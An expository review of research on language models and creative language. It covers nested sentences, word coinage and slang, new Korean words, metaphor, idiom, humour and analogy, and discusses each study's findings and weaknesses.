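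For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 such sentences with one to six embedded clauses and asked 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences were plausible. In the other half, each noun was paired with an action typical of another noun, so an aeroplane might whistle and a bicycle might taxi along a runway. A reader who follows the grammar should do equally well on both halves.

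Without written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly when the sentence had one embedded clause and 24–52% when it had six. With three or more clauses, they did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. On the simplest questions about sentences with six clauses, such as who did what, Claude got 81% right when the sentence was plausible and 43% when it was not. Claude evidently relied on what usually happens in the world when it could not work out the grammar.

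Reasoning before answering removed most of that difference, raising Claude's scores on the same questions to 95% and 92%. This suggests the model had learned the rule for matching nouns with verbs but could not apply it six times in a single step. Reasoning sometimes caused errors on easy questions, when a model counted the nouns correctly and then switched to a wrong answer.

The hardest questions, about the "consequence" of an animal's "involvement", are less reliable evidence because the model has to guess what the question means as well as analyse the sentence. The comparison with people is also weak, because only 24 volunteers took part and each score rests on three people answering six questions. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% with one clause to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four, which is probably noise. People clearly find these sentences hard too, and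 a fluent writer would avoid them. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Coining words on request

Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 24 students and 24 models. Four tasks required new words, such as a name for someone who relies completely on chatbots. The other four required metaphors and similar expressions, such as an original name for small angry dogs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, and the models scored higher in six of the eight tasks.

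A program that uses GPT-4 produced these scores. It rated the originality of each answer, the distance in meaning between a person's answers, and elaboration, measured by word count. The models' lead was statistically reliable for the first two but not for elaboration. Earlier research found that the program's ratings agree well with human ratings, but Dinu and colleagues collected no human ratings of these answers. A program built on a language model might also give higher scores to the kind of wording language models produce.

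For example, the scoring program placed one student in the middle of the students, although his answers were by far the most unusual of the 48 participants' by a separate measure of how much each person's answers differed from everyone else's. His words included "LLMoron" for the chatbot addict and "barkative" for something to do with dogs.

On that separate measure, 15 of the 24 most distinctive participants were human, but so was the least distinctive one. When Dinu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models mostly followed the normal rules of word formation, as in "chatreliant", and used them to coin many words, such as "oinkectomy" and "pawtato". The students bent the rules more readily. They added "-ish" to verbs, as in "scrollish", and called the angry dogs "electrocuted hotdogs". The models preferred alliteration, as in "tiny temper tantrum terrors".

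The study fits other evidence that models' answers resemble one another, but it is a weak test of whether students or models are more inventive. All the students were non-native speakers of English, so they may have broken some rules by mistake. Four of the 24 models were repeat runs of others with more random sampling. The average scores also differ only slightly, and many students outscored many models.

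Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared slang from an online dictionary with slang made up by GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model. People's slang was fairly evenly divided between new words and old words with new meanings, like "sick" for "excellent". The models mostly made up new words, even when the researchers gave them meanings from the dictionary to express. Human slang was often about sex and money and full of swearing, whereas GPT-4o invented words for energy, laughter and pleasant surprises. Wu and Sun suspect that post-training against offensive output caused this difference in subjects.

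When an old word is given a new meaning, the listener has to work out the connection, as with coercion, while a new compound can often be understood from its parts. GPT-4o's coinages had more parts than human ones on average, and the parts of its compounds were closer in meaning to the whole. Slang of that kind is easy to understand, but it lacks the obscurity that lets a group exclude outsiders. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a dictionary contains expressions that somebody thought worth recording, while the models' output was not selected in this way.

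### Words newer than the training data

A word that first appeared after a model's training cutoff is a natural version of a nonce word. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words, found the year each first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. Korean is a demanding case because its speakers form words in many ways. For example, "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence, combines one syllable from each of three longer words.

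The 13 commercial models could define 35% of the older words on average, but only 11% of the words from after the cutoff. A single example sentence raised the average for the new words to 31%, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 20% to 42%. When the models had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 83% of the time for new words. Choosing is easier than defining, partly because a model can eliminate the wrong options.

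A low score for a word in isolation is weak evidence about fluency, because a Korean speaker who had never come across "gapbunssa" might not guess its meaning either. The improvement from seeing the word in one sentence is more informative. People also pick up many words from context, and the improvement shows that the models can do so without further training. Even with the sentence, they failed to define about two-thirds of the new words, although a single sentence often fits several meanings.

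Kim and colleagues also tested whether models would coin the same words as Koreans had. They used only words that the model had been unable to define, which makes it less likely that the model was remembering the answer. When given the parts of each word, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the existing word 63% of the time, and the commercial models averaged 37%. Adding a description of the meaning and a sample sentence raised that average only to 40%, so most of the successes came from knowing how Korean combines such parts. Exact matches are a good measure of that knowledge, but they don't measure invention well because a model that coined a better word would get no credit.

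In the last experiment, four copies of a model played members of an online community in which a real word had emerged, but nobody told them to invent anything. With the commercial models, at least two of the four copies had adopted the same new name by the end in 69% of cases on average, and with GPT-5.6 Sol in every case. The models favoured abbreviations. The results depended on how the researchers set up the conversation, and four copies of one model also agree more easily than four people, whose habits of speech would differ.

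## Metaphor, idiom, irony and humour

Speakers can say something new by coining a word, but more often they use old words in new ways. A metaphor describes one thing, the tenor, as if it were another, the vehicle. In "Time is a landlord", time is the tenor and a landlord is the vehicle.

Figurative language is a popular test for language models because it seems to combine several things they should find hard. A new metaphor is deliberately improbable, which looks like a problem for a system that learns by prediction. Its literal meaning is often false, so the reader has to look for another one. Finding that meaning also takes knowledge that the sentence leaves out. To understand "time is a landlord", for example, the reader has to know about landlords and rent.

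Conventional metaphors are easier for a model than novel ones. Dictionaries list the sense of "attack" used in "attack an argument", and a model can learn it like any other sense, whereas a novel metaphor requires the reader to work out the connection. Producing a metaphor is also a different task from interpreting one. A reader is given both the tenor and the vehicle and only has to find what they share, while a writer must choose a vehicle from thousands of candidates and recognise a good one. A model can therefore misunderstand metaphors, or it can understand them but lack the taste to avoid stale or clumsy ones in its own writing.

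### Interpreting new metaphors

To test whether a model can interpret metaphors, researchers need good metaphors that its training text does not already explain. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain metaphors from Serbian poetry translated into English. Human judges, who did not know that an AI was involved, rated its explanations above those of college students. However, college students are not expert readers of poetry, and judges may prefer an explanation partly because it is well written.

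Ichien and colleagues called this an emergent ability, one that appears in large models without specific training for it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) dispute that description in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*. They ran experiments on several collections of metaphors, including tests of whether a metaphor in a text affects the conclusions a model draws from it. They attribute the models' performance to surface features of the text, examples in the prompt and knowledge of language. Relying on surface features would be a shortcut, but human readers also use examples and their knowledge of the language, so this explanation weakens the case for the models' ability less than it seems to.

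Smaller models still make mistakes with simple metaphors. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked eight open models whether a paraphrase fitted a metaphor, for example whether "The cake is heaven" means the cake is delicious. The models were right 70–86% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The largest had around 70 billion parameters, and all eight were at least a year old.

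### How models represent metaphor

Li and colleagues also looked for where a model represents that a sentence is metaphorical. They gave it pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and asked it to label each sentence literal or metaphoric. They then copied the internal activity at one token from one run into the other to see whether the label changed. Copying had a strong effect at the word that differed, at the full stop ending the sentence, and at the position just before the answer. The effect at the full stop suggests that the model has classified the sentence by that point.

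Like Maar and colleagues in their study of rhymes, the researchers computed an average difference between internal vectors, here between those for metaphorical and literal sentences at the full stop. For sentences that seven models had labelled wrongly, they then shifted the internal activity along the direction of this difference, towards the correct label. This corrected 54–88% of the errors, depending on the model.

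The direction also changed what the models wrote. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was asked to explain "icy" in "The pavement was icy", it answered "extremely cold and slippery", but with the metaphor direction added, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the seven models, this turned 26–52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but the opposite change worked only 3–28% of the time. Another language model classified the explanations, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 100.

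In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a program to find the part of a model's activity that carries this distinction. A version trained on many kinds of adjective, such as those for temperature, taste and texture, usually worked better than versions trained on a single kind. More training data may explain some of this advantage, but in one model most of it remained when the amount of data was equal. The models seem to have a fairly general distinction between literal and figurative uses, which would be surprising if they had only memorized individual phrases. But "unfriendly" is an established meaning of "icy", so the steering mostly switched between two senses the model had already learned. It doesn't show that the model can invent new senses or distinguish good ones from bad ones.

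### Whether low probability makes a metaphor fresh

If a fresh metaphor is an unlikely one, surprisal should predict which metaphors people find novel. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models, mainly on a collection of English texts containing about 15,000 metaphorical nouns, verbs and other content words. In an earlier study, volunteers had looked at these metaphors four at a time and picked the most novel and the most conventional. Only 353 words, or 2.3%, scored high enough to count as novel.

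The smallest version of GPT-2 gave the best predictions. In random pairs of one novel and one conventional metaphor, the novel one had the higher surprisal 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to 84% when the model saw the rest of the sentence before predicting the word. In "The arrested water shone and danced", GPT-2 gave "arrested" a probability of about 1 in 970 when it had seen only "The", and about 1 in 950,000 when it had also seen the rest of the sentence. Many words can follow "The", so the metaphor becomes surprising only when the reader reaches "water".

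The highest correlation between surprisal and the novelty scores was 0.50, so surprisal accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest comes from the human judgements. Momen and colleagues present "arrested" as an example of a novel metaphor, but it scored below the cut-off for novelty, while "danced", a fairly familiar way to describe water, scored above it.

Part of the correlation probably reflects rare words rather than novel metaphors. In this collection, larger models predicted novelty less well than smaller ones, and Momen and colleagues suggest this is because the novelty scores partly track how common a word is. They therefore also used a set of 104 words that each appear in one conventional and one novel metaphor, so the word alone cannot distinguish the two uses. On this set, larger models did better. GPT-2 gave the novel use a higher surprisal than a conventional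 one 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest Qwen model.

Low probability is part of what makes a metaphor fresh, but it isn't enough, because nonsense is improbable too. Momen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the language model BERT gave novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones but did not clearly separate them from nonsense. "Time is a landlord" and "Time is a cupboard" may both be very unlikely, but only the first makes sense as a metaphor. Raising a model's temperature therefore isn't enough to make it produce fresh metaphors.

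### Writing metaphors

People like metaphors that language models help to write. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors alone, with a model's suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, or with the model's help on the explanation only. Another 351 people then rated the results for novelty, surprise, aptness and the quality of the explanation, without knowing whether AI had helped. Writers who received ideas from the model got higher ratings. They were free to reject its suggestions, so the ratings also reflect their own choices, but the model's ideas evidently helped.

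The same ideas from the model made the metaphors more alike. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor's vector was to the average of the others on its topic. For native speakers, the similarity was 0.42 when they worked alone and 0.46 when they used the model's ideas. For non-native speakers, it was 0.40 and 0.45. When the model only helped with explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before.

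Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors while playing the participants, matching their ages, education and first languages. Every model's set was less varied than every human set, including the set that relied on AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most varied metaphors of the three, with 75.3% of the variety of people working alone. This fits the finding that a river appears in most models' metaphors for time, and it adds a human baseline, although the vectors used to measure variety also pick up shared wording. Raising the temperature increased variety only up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 went further, and one in seven of its words was gibberish.

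Models also overuse certain figures of speech. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) asked six models for one-sentence literary texts about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair, and compared them with 100 texts on the same subjects that Persian speakers had posted online. Two people labelled the figures of speech. GPT-4.1 used a simile in all 100 of its texts, while the human writers used a more balanced mix of metaphors and similes. The model also used more figures of speech in total than any other model. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the researchers favoured human texts that contained at least one figure of speech, but that should have made the human texts look more ornate.

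The images were repetitive too. In its texts about hope, Gemma 3 used "night" 19 times and "dark" and "light" 17 times each. The most common images in the human texts about hope, "sky" and "gaze", appeared three times each. DeepSeek-R1 used the same sentence, comparing love to a silent song, in answers to three different requests. DeepSeek-R1 still got the highest score for creativity, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the scores, not people. Tourajmehr and colleagues had also tried using language models to label the figures of speech, but gave up because the models confused similes with metaphors.

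Each simile in a text may be clear, but putting one in every sentence is a failure of taste, much like the alliteration that models overused in the creativity test by Dinu and colleagues. The stock images might have a deeper cause than poor taste. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites a study in which models did not rely on sensory and bodily features when they produced metaphors. If that still holds for newer models, it would support the view that contact with the world matters for figurative writing.

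### Idiom and irony

The wording of an idiom is easier to predict than that of a fresh metaphor. After "bite the", the word "bullet" is likely, so a model that predicts text well should reproduce common idioms easily. Irony is harder because the same words can be sincere or not. For example, "I love your shirt" is a compliment on its own, but not when followed by "for now".

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 211 American students on 240 sentences, including these. Some were idiomatic, sarcastic, funny or full of recent slang. People and models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning. The researchers compared the average ratings and also which sentences each group treated as similar. If people gave two idioms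 nearly the same ratings and a model gave them very different ones, the model would do badly on the second measure even if its averages were right.

GPT-4 came closest to the students. Its average ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the type of sentence. All the models did worse when the researchers compared which sentences seemed similar, especially for idioms and slang. The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, showed no relationship with the students on sarcastic sentences in one version of the test. Two random halves of the students agreed with each other more closely than any model did with the students. Size made little difference among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, the largest of which came out in 2026.

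This is weak evidence that models misunderstand idioms. A model could interpret "under the weather" correctly and still score it differently from people for how loud or sentimental it is. Some of the questions, such as whether a sentence is "relevant to you", also make little sense for a model. The human baseline is demanding too, because it compares the averages of two groups, and one student's ratings would probably match the group less well. Bollepally and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 did better than people on tightly controlled tests of implied meaning in short dialogues. In another study they cite, models failed when the answer depended on what a speaker knew or intended, as irony often does.

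### Incongruity and timing

Most attempts to program humour start from the theory that it comes from incongruity. A joke leads the reader to expect one thing and delivers another that also makes sense. One of Bollepally and colleagues' sentences is "I used to be a baker because I kneaded dough", where "kneaded dough" can also be heard as needing money. The version without the joke, "I used to be a baker, and had to knead dough", has only one meaning. In written jokes, timing depends on word order and length. The surprise usually works best near the end, when nothing before it gives it away and no explanation follows.

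In *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of research on computer-generated humour, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) argue that language modelling works against incongruity because it maximises the likelihood of text. This doesn't follow for a base model, which learns to match human writing, including jokes. Jokes become predictable when the sampling method or post-training favours the most likely output.

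A good punchline is also only partly surprising. One method in the survey takes a sentence containing "died", changes the word to "dyed", and puts a related word near the beginning, which could produce "The hairdresser dyed peacefully in her sleep". "Dyed" is very unlikely next to "peacefully in her sleep", but "hairdresser" makes it less unlikely. A next-token distribution depends on all the earlier text, so it can represent this kind of surprise.

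Models have nevertheless had trouble with puns, especially those that depend on sound. The survey reports that they were better at explaining puns on one word with two meanings than puns on two words that sound alike. Tokens represent spelling, so a model has to learn from indirect evidence that "kneaded" and "needed" sound the same. Loakman and colleagues give the example of a couple doing a crossword, whose answers read "never gun ugh give ewe Up". To get the joke, a reader has to hear the words in their head and know both the Rick Astley song and the internet prank based on it. Hearing a joke may help a model only a little. When researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a recording as well as the text, its explanations improved by about 2.5–4%.

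Missing background knowledge causes other failures. Jokes about current events were among the hardest for models to explain. In a study of captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest, people preferred human explanations to GPT-4's in 68% of cases.

Models also wrote what the survey calls lazy puns, such as "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time". The sentence uses "dock" twice, once for each meaning, so the reader has nothing to discover. A model could write this because it doesn't understand how puns work or because it has learned that good answers make everything clear, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

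### Which model is funniest, and according to whom

In *HumorRank* (2026), Ajayi and Mitra ran a joke-writing tournament between nine models. Each model wrote a joke for each of 700 prompts, many of them news headlines, and a judge compared every pair of jokes on the same prompt. GPT-5 came first, winning 84% of its comparisons. The tournament included no human-written jokes, so the ranking doesn't show whether even the winner is funny by human standards.

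The judges were also language models, which is a reason for caution. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model gave perfect scores for originality and creativity to every story written by a model, while human judges found little difference in quality between stories by people and stories by models. Ajayi and Mitra checked their judges for bias. The main judge, Llama 3.3, ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, and a second judge produced almost the same ranking. Three people also judged 90 of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 among themselves and 0.43 with the main judge included, so the judge disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with one another. But all of these jokes came from models, so these checks could not show whether the judges preferred models' jokes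 to human ones.

In *HumorGen* (2026), the same researchers, Ajayi and Mitra, tried to train a funnier model. They had two larger models write jokes in six personas, including a cynic, an absurdist and an anxious overthinker, each based on a theory of humour. Llama 3.3 ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned from the ten best. It came third in a tournament of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other much larger models. But the main judge was Llama 3.3, which had also chosen the training examples, so part of the success may come from learning that judge's preferences, although a second judge largely agreed with the ranking. When three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, the main judge matched their consensus on only 58.3%, where guessing would match at most about half.

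Versions of the small model that also learned from the larger models' reasoning usually ranked lower, even though reasoning should help with jokes by letting a model find the punchline before writing the set-up. One of these versions did well with the second judge. Ajayi and Mitra think training on the reasoning made the models explain their jokes. Across the tournament, the main judge listed "weak punchline" as a fault in 69% of losing jokes, "cliché" in 65% and "overexplained" in 22%.

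The judge rated the small model much worse after further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian. Ajayi and Mitra attribute this to stand-up's dependence on live delivery, but the judge was a language model, and a bias toward the style of other models could also have contributed.

Word games can train models to make associations without anyone having to judge the quality of their writing. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out several words on a board and avoid the others. "Platform", for example, could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a simplified version, rewarding them for correct guesses. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity tests, while the two smaller models became less creative but better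 at reasoning. Linking distant ideas is useful for metaphors and jokes, but the game doesn't reward clues for being funny or beautiful.

### Comprehension and taste in recent models

Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, compared models' taste in jokes with people's more directly. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with their funniest card. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from the game's website, in each of which a player had chosen from ten cards. They gave each round twice to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the cards in a different order each time. Neither the players nor the models wrote their own jokes.

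The models chose the same card as the player 13–18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. Choosing the card most popular with players overall would have matched 19% of the time, but that rule uses data on human choices that the models did not have. Even a program trained on those choices reached only 20%. Only one player judged each round, so it is unclear how often two people would agree. If tastes differ a lot, 18% may be close to the best possible score.

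The models agreed with one another 21–45% of the time and shared preferences that the players didn't. Four of the five chose jokes about the body in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose jokes about politics and identity less often than people did. Some of their choices depended on the order of the cards rather than the content. DeepSeek favoured the third card on the list and Grok the last. When Fettach and colleagues shuffled the cards, each model repeated its own choice only 50–63% of the time.

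These models came out in the second half of 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced less varied metaphors than people, came out in early 2026. The evidence for poor comprehension is mostly older. The survey's results on puns and topical jokes predate 2026, and the differences in how models and students rate idioms may not be misunderstandings. The leading models of late 2026 quite possibly still miss some jokes that depend on sound or on very recent events, but these studies don't test those models. The evidence is stronger that models with good comprehension still choose from too narrow a range of expressions, because it comes from newer models and covers both metaphors and jokes.

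## Analogy

An analogy compares two things by the way their parts are related. A resistor limits electric current much as a narrow pipe limits the flow of water, even though current doesn't look like water. Many metaphors rest on analogies, and some researchers think all use of words does. If they are right, a system unable to make analogies could not write even plain prose well.

### Two accounts of analogy

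The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is the best-known defender of that view. In his essay *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, he describes a concept as a package of analogies. One of his examples is the word "shadow". Dry land behind a mountain range lies in its rain shadow. One could call the green patch under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow, and a young swimmer may live in the shadow of a mother who swam in the Olympics. In each case, something large blocks something else. "Rain shadow" is a standard term and "snow shadow" is not, but Hofstadter sees no sharp line between conventional and new uses of a word.

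Proverbs work by analogy. Someone who says "that's the pot calling the kettle black" has matched a situation to a pattern, and the listener has to make the same match. Hofstadter dislikes the phrase "analogical reasoning" because it suggests a special skill for solving problems. He thinks people make analogies all the time, usually without trying.

Most of his evidence is introspective, and a theory that counts every use of a word as an analogy is hard to refute. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), gives a narrower account with testable predictions. It proposes that people match the objects in one domain with the objects in another, carry over the relations between them, and mostly ignore each object's attributes. In "The atom is like the solar system", the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. People don't infer that the nucleus is yellow,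 but they do infer that the electrons revolve around it, as the planets revolve around the sun.

When people compare an atom to the solar system, they don't carry over every relation. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass seems relevant to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. The sun's greater mass helps explain why the planets go around it and not the reverse, whereas its heat has nothing to do with their orbits.

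Her account also explains why "Time is a landlord" is a better metaphor than "Time is a cupboard". A landlord lets a tenant stay in return for regular payments and evicts the tenant when the payments stop. If time is the landlord and a person is the tenant, the reader can infer an eviction that the metaphor doesn't mention. A cupboard has shelves and a door, but it is hard to find anything in time that corresponds to them.

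### Why text predictors might fail

Analogy looks like a weak point for a system that learns by predicting text. Training rewards a model for learning which words occur together, but an analogy can link situations that have hardly any words in common. A model might match two stories because both mention a sailor, and miss that one of them has the same plot as a story about a teacher. Success is also hard to interpret, because the model could be recalling or imitating one of the many worked analogies on the web.

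Predicting the end of a fable or an explanation often requires following the relations within it. Even word vectors capture simple relations, such as those between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors roughly form a parallelogram. A convincing test therefore needs analogies that are harder than those between single words and that the model is unlikely to have read.

### Letter strings

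Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles as a simple way to study analogy. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Harder versions double the letters, reverse their order or put other letters between them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students, and GPT-3 did better on average. It also did better than a group of 40 students at completing grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Students beat it only at recognising analogies between stories. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to find analogies without being directly trained to do so.

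But GPT-3's training text contained the alphabet in its usual order many times, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) therefore used modified puzzles that were less likely to appear in training text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and supplied the new order with each puzzle.

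Suppose the new alphabet begins x, l, k, w, b. If "x l k" becomes "x l w", what does "l k w" become? The last letter of the first string, k, has changed to w, the next letter in the new alphabet. The letter after w is b, so the answer is "l k b". A solver that used the ordinary alphabet instead would write "l k x".

Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. Yet the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new order, so they seem to have understood the instructions. People and models both did badly on the hardest puzzles, with people solving 26% and GPT-4 solving 20%.

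The grids of digits gave a similar result. Moving the empty cell from its usual place in the bottom right corner reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the usual grids and 77% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or people. The models had evidently learned something more general than facts about digits, but they could apply it reliably only in a familiar layout.

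Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models can also solve puzzles with shuffled alphabets. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) write in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* that the models in that work did better when they could run code for operations such as counting. Allowing code seems fair if the aim is to test analogy, since a person can count along a printed alphabet with a finger, and a model that finds the right relation but miscounts has failed at counting. But it makes the results hard to compare with those of models that couldn't run code.

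Long and colleagues gave five newer models 1,200 puzzles each, all with the same scrambled alphabet. Half the puzzles used neighbouring letters in that alphabet, as in "x l k", and half used letters two places apart, as in "x k b".

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
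| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5% with letters two places apart, so only GLM-5.3 did worse than they had.

Reasoning for longer helped GPT-5.4. It solved 89.33% of the puzzles with neighbouring letters at low effort and more than 99% at high effort, which took only about two seconds more per puzzle. Time doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between models, though, because GLM-5.3 was both the slowest and the least accurate on these puzzles.

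Several models had particular trouble repairing a string with a wrong letter, such as turning "x l b w" into "x l k w". With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 repaired 48% of the strings, GLM-5.3 repaired 7% and Qwen3.8-27B repaired 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was weakest at sorting, with 30%, while GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every type of puzzle. Repair may be harder because the solver has to work out which letter is wrong before replacing it, but accuracy scores aren't enough to confirm this.

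Long and colleagues tested only one scrambled alphabet and no puzzles that combine several changes. Newer models may also have been trained on puzzles of this type, which researchers have discussed since 2023. Even so, a model that still writes one token at a time now solves puzzles on which earlier failures looked like evidence of a general weakness. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested models without written reasoning, so part of the weakness they found may have come from the models having to answer immediately.

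### Stories with the same plot

Stories are closer to ordinary language than strings of letters are. In a set of 18 problems that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993, the reader decides which of two stories is analogous to a third. In one problem, the original story is about a teacher who wants a raise. The principal raises his own salary and says there is no money for the teachers, and the teacher sets fire to the principal's office in revenge. The two possible answers describe nearly the same events with different causes. In both, a sailor who wants a few days on land attacks the captain's cabin with dynamite. In the right answer, he does so because the captain has announced a holiday for himself alone. In the wrong one, he acts out of impatience, and the crew then has to stay on board to repair the ship.

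Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, ran four models 100 times on each problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 85.4% of the time and GPT-4o 82.3%, compared with 84.7% for people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about what to look for, the two models' scores rose to 91.5% and 88.5%.

Two solvers can have the same average and still succeed on different problems, so Inani and colleagues also compared the results problem by problem. Only the scores of GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, correlated reliably with people's (0.53), and only without hints. The other models' low correlations are weak evidence that they work differently from people, because there were only 18 problems and some scores were close to the maximum.

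Individual failures are more informative. The models did much worse than people on a story about a mockingbird that sings all summer. When it gets cold, the bird sings for a squirrel, hoping for seeds in return, but the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In the right answer, a mother refuses her son a loan because the gift he brought her is junk; in the wrong one, it's because he wasted his time while she worked hard. That is the moral of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper, in which the grasshopper also sings all summer. The models may have matched the new story to the fable, though Inani and colleagues don't discuss this.

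The problems also contain shortcuts. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the right answer often follows the original story sentence by sentence. When they reworded the right answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, while people's fell from 78% to 70%. In Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 also did better when the right story came first, choosing it in 16 of the 18 problems, compared with 11 when it came second. Inani and colleagues avoided that bias by presenting both orders equally often. They also used BERT, a smaller and older model, to turn each story into a vector, and picked the answer whose vector was closer to the original's. This method was right in 14 of the 18 problems, or 78%. A score of 85% is therefore only modest evidence that a model follows cause and effect, especially since the models may have read these stories in training.

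### Relations inside the network

A model's internal activity can help show whether it matches relations or uses a shortcut. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only cases in which the model could identify both books' authors but could not get the answer from "*1984* is to" alone.

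When a model answered correctly, its middle and upper layers often contained the relation "author of" in a form that Lee and colleagues could decode. When it failed, they found the relation there much less often, although information about the individual books and writers was intact. Replacing the first pair with one from a successful case corrected up to 38% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the internal vector for "Jane Austen" to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to another 38%. So a model can find a relation and still fail to apply it, whereas people usually apply a relation easily once they have found it.

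Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activity whether two stories were analogous or merely used similar words. In the middle layers of a Qwen model, the probes were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also looked for pairs of words, one from each story, whose vectors were more similar to each other than to any other word's in the opposite story. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". The right story had more such pairs with the original than the misleading story did when the model chose correctly, but the misleading story often had more when the model chose wrongly.

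*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) argues that language models reproduce only the results of human analogy, by completely different mechanisms. The word pairs are some evidence against this, because one-to-one matching is among the principles that Donvito and Lieto derive from Gentner's theory. But Lee and colleagues found only that the pairs correlate with success, so the models may not use them to choose an answer.

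Probes might also find analogies that a model represents but fails to report. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could detect with how well models ranked candidates when asked. One test used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. For instance, a story about the hardships of starting a business makes the same point as one about a village girl whose setbacks make her stronger. Models ranked 20 candidates by how well they matched a given story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Small Llama models scored about 0.35 and put a matching story above a non-matching one slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing. Probes of their activity also scored about 0.35, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge.

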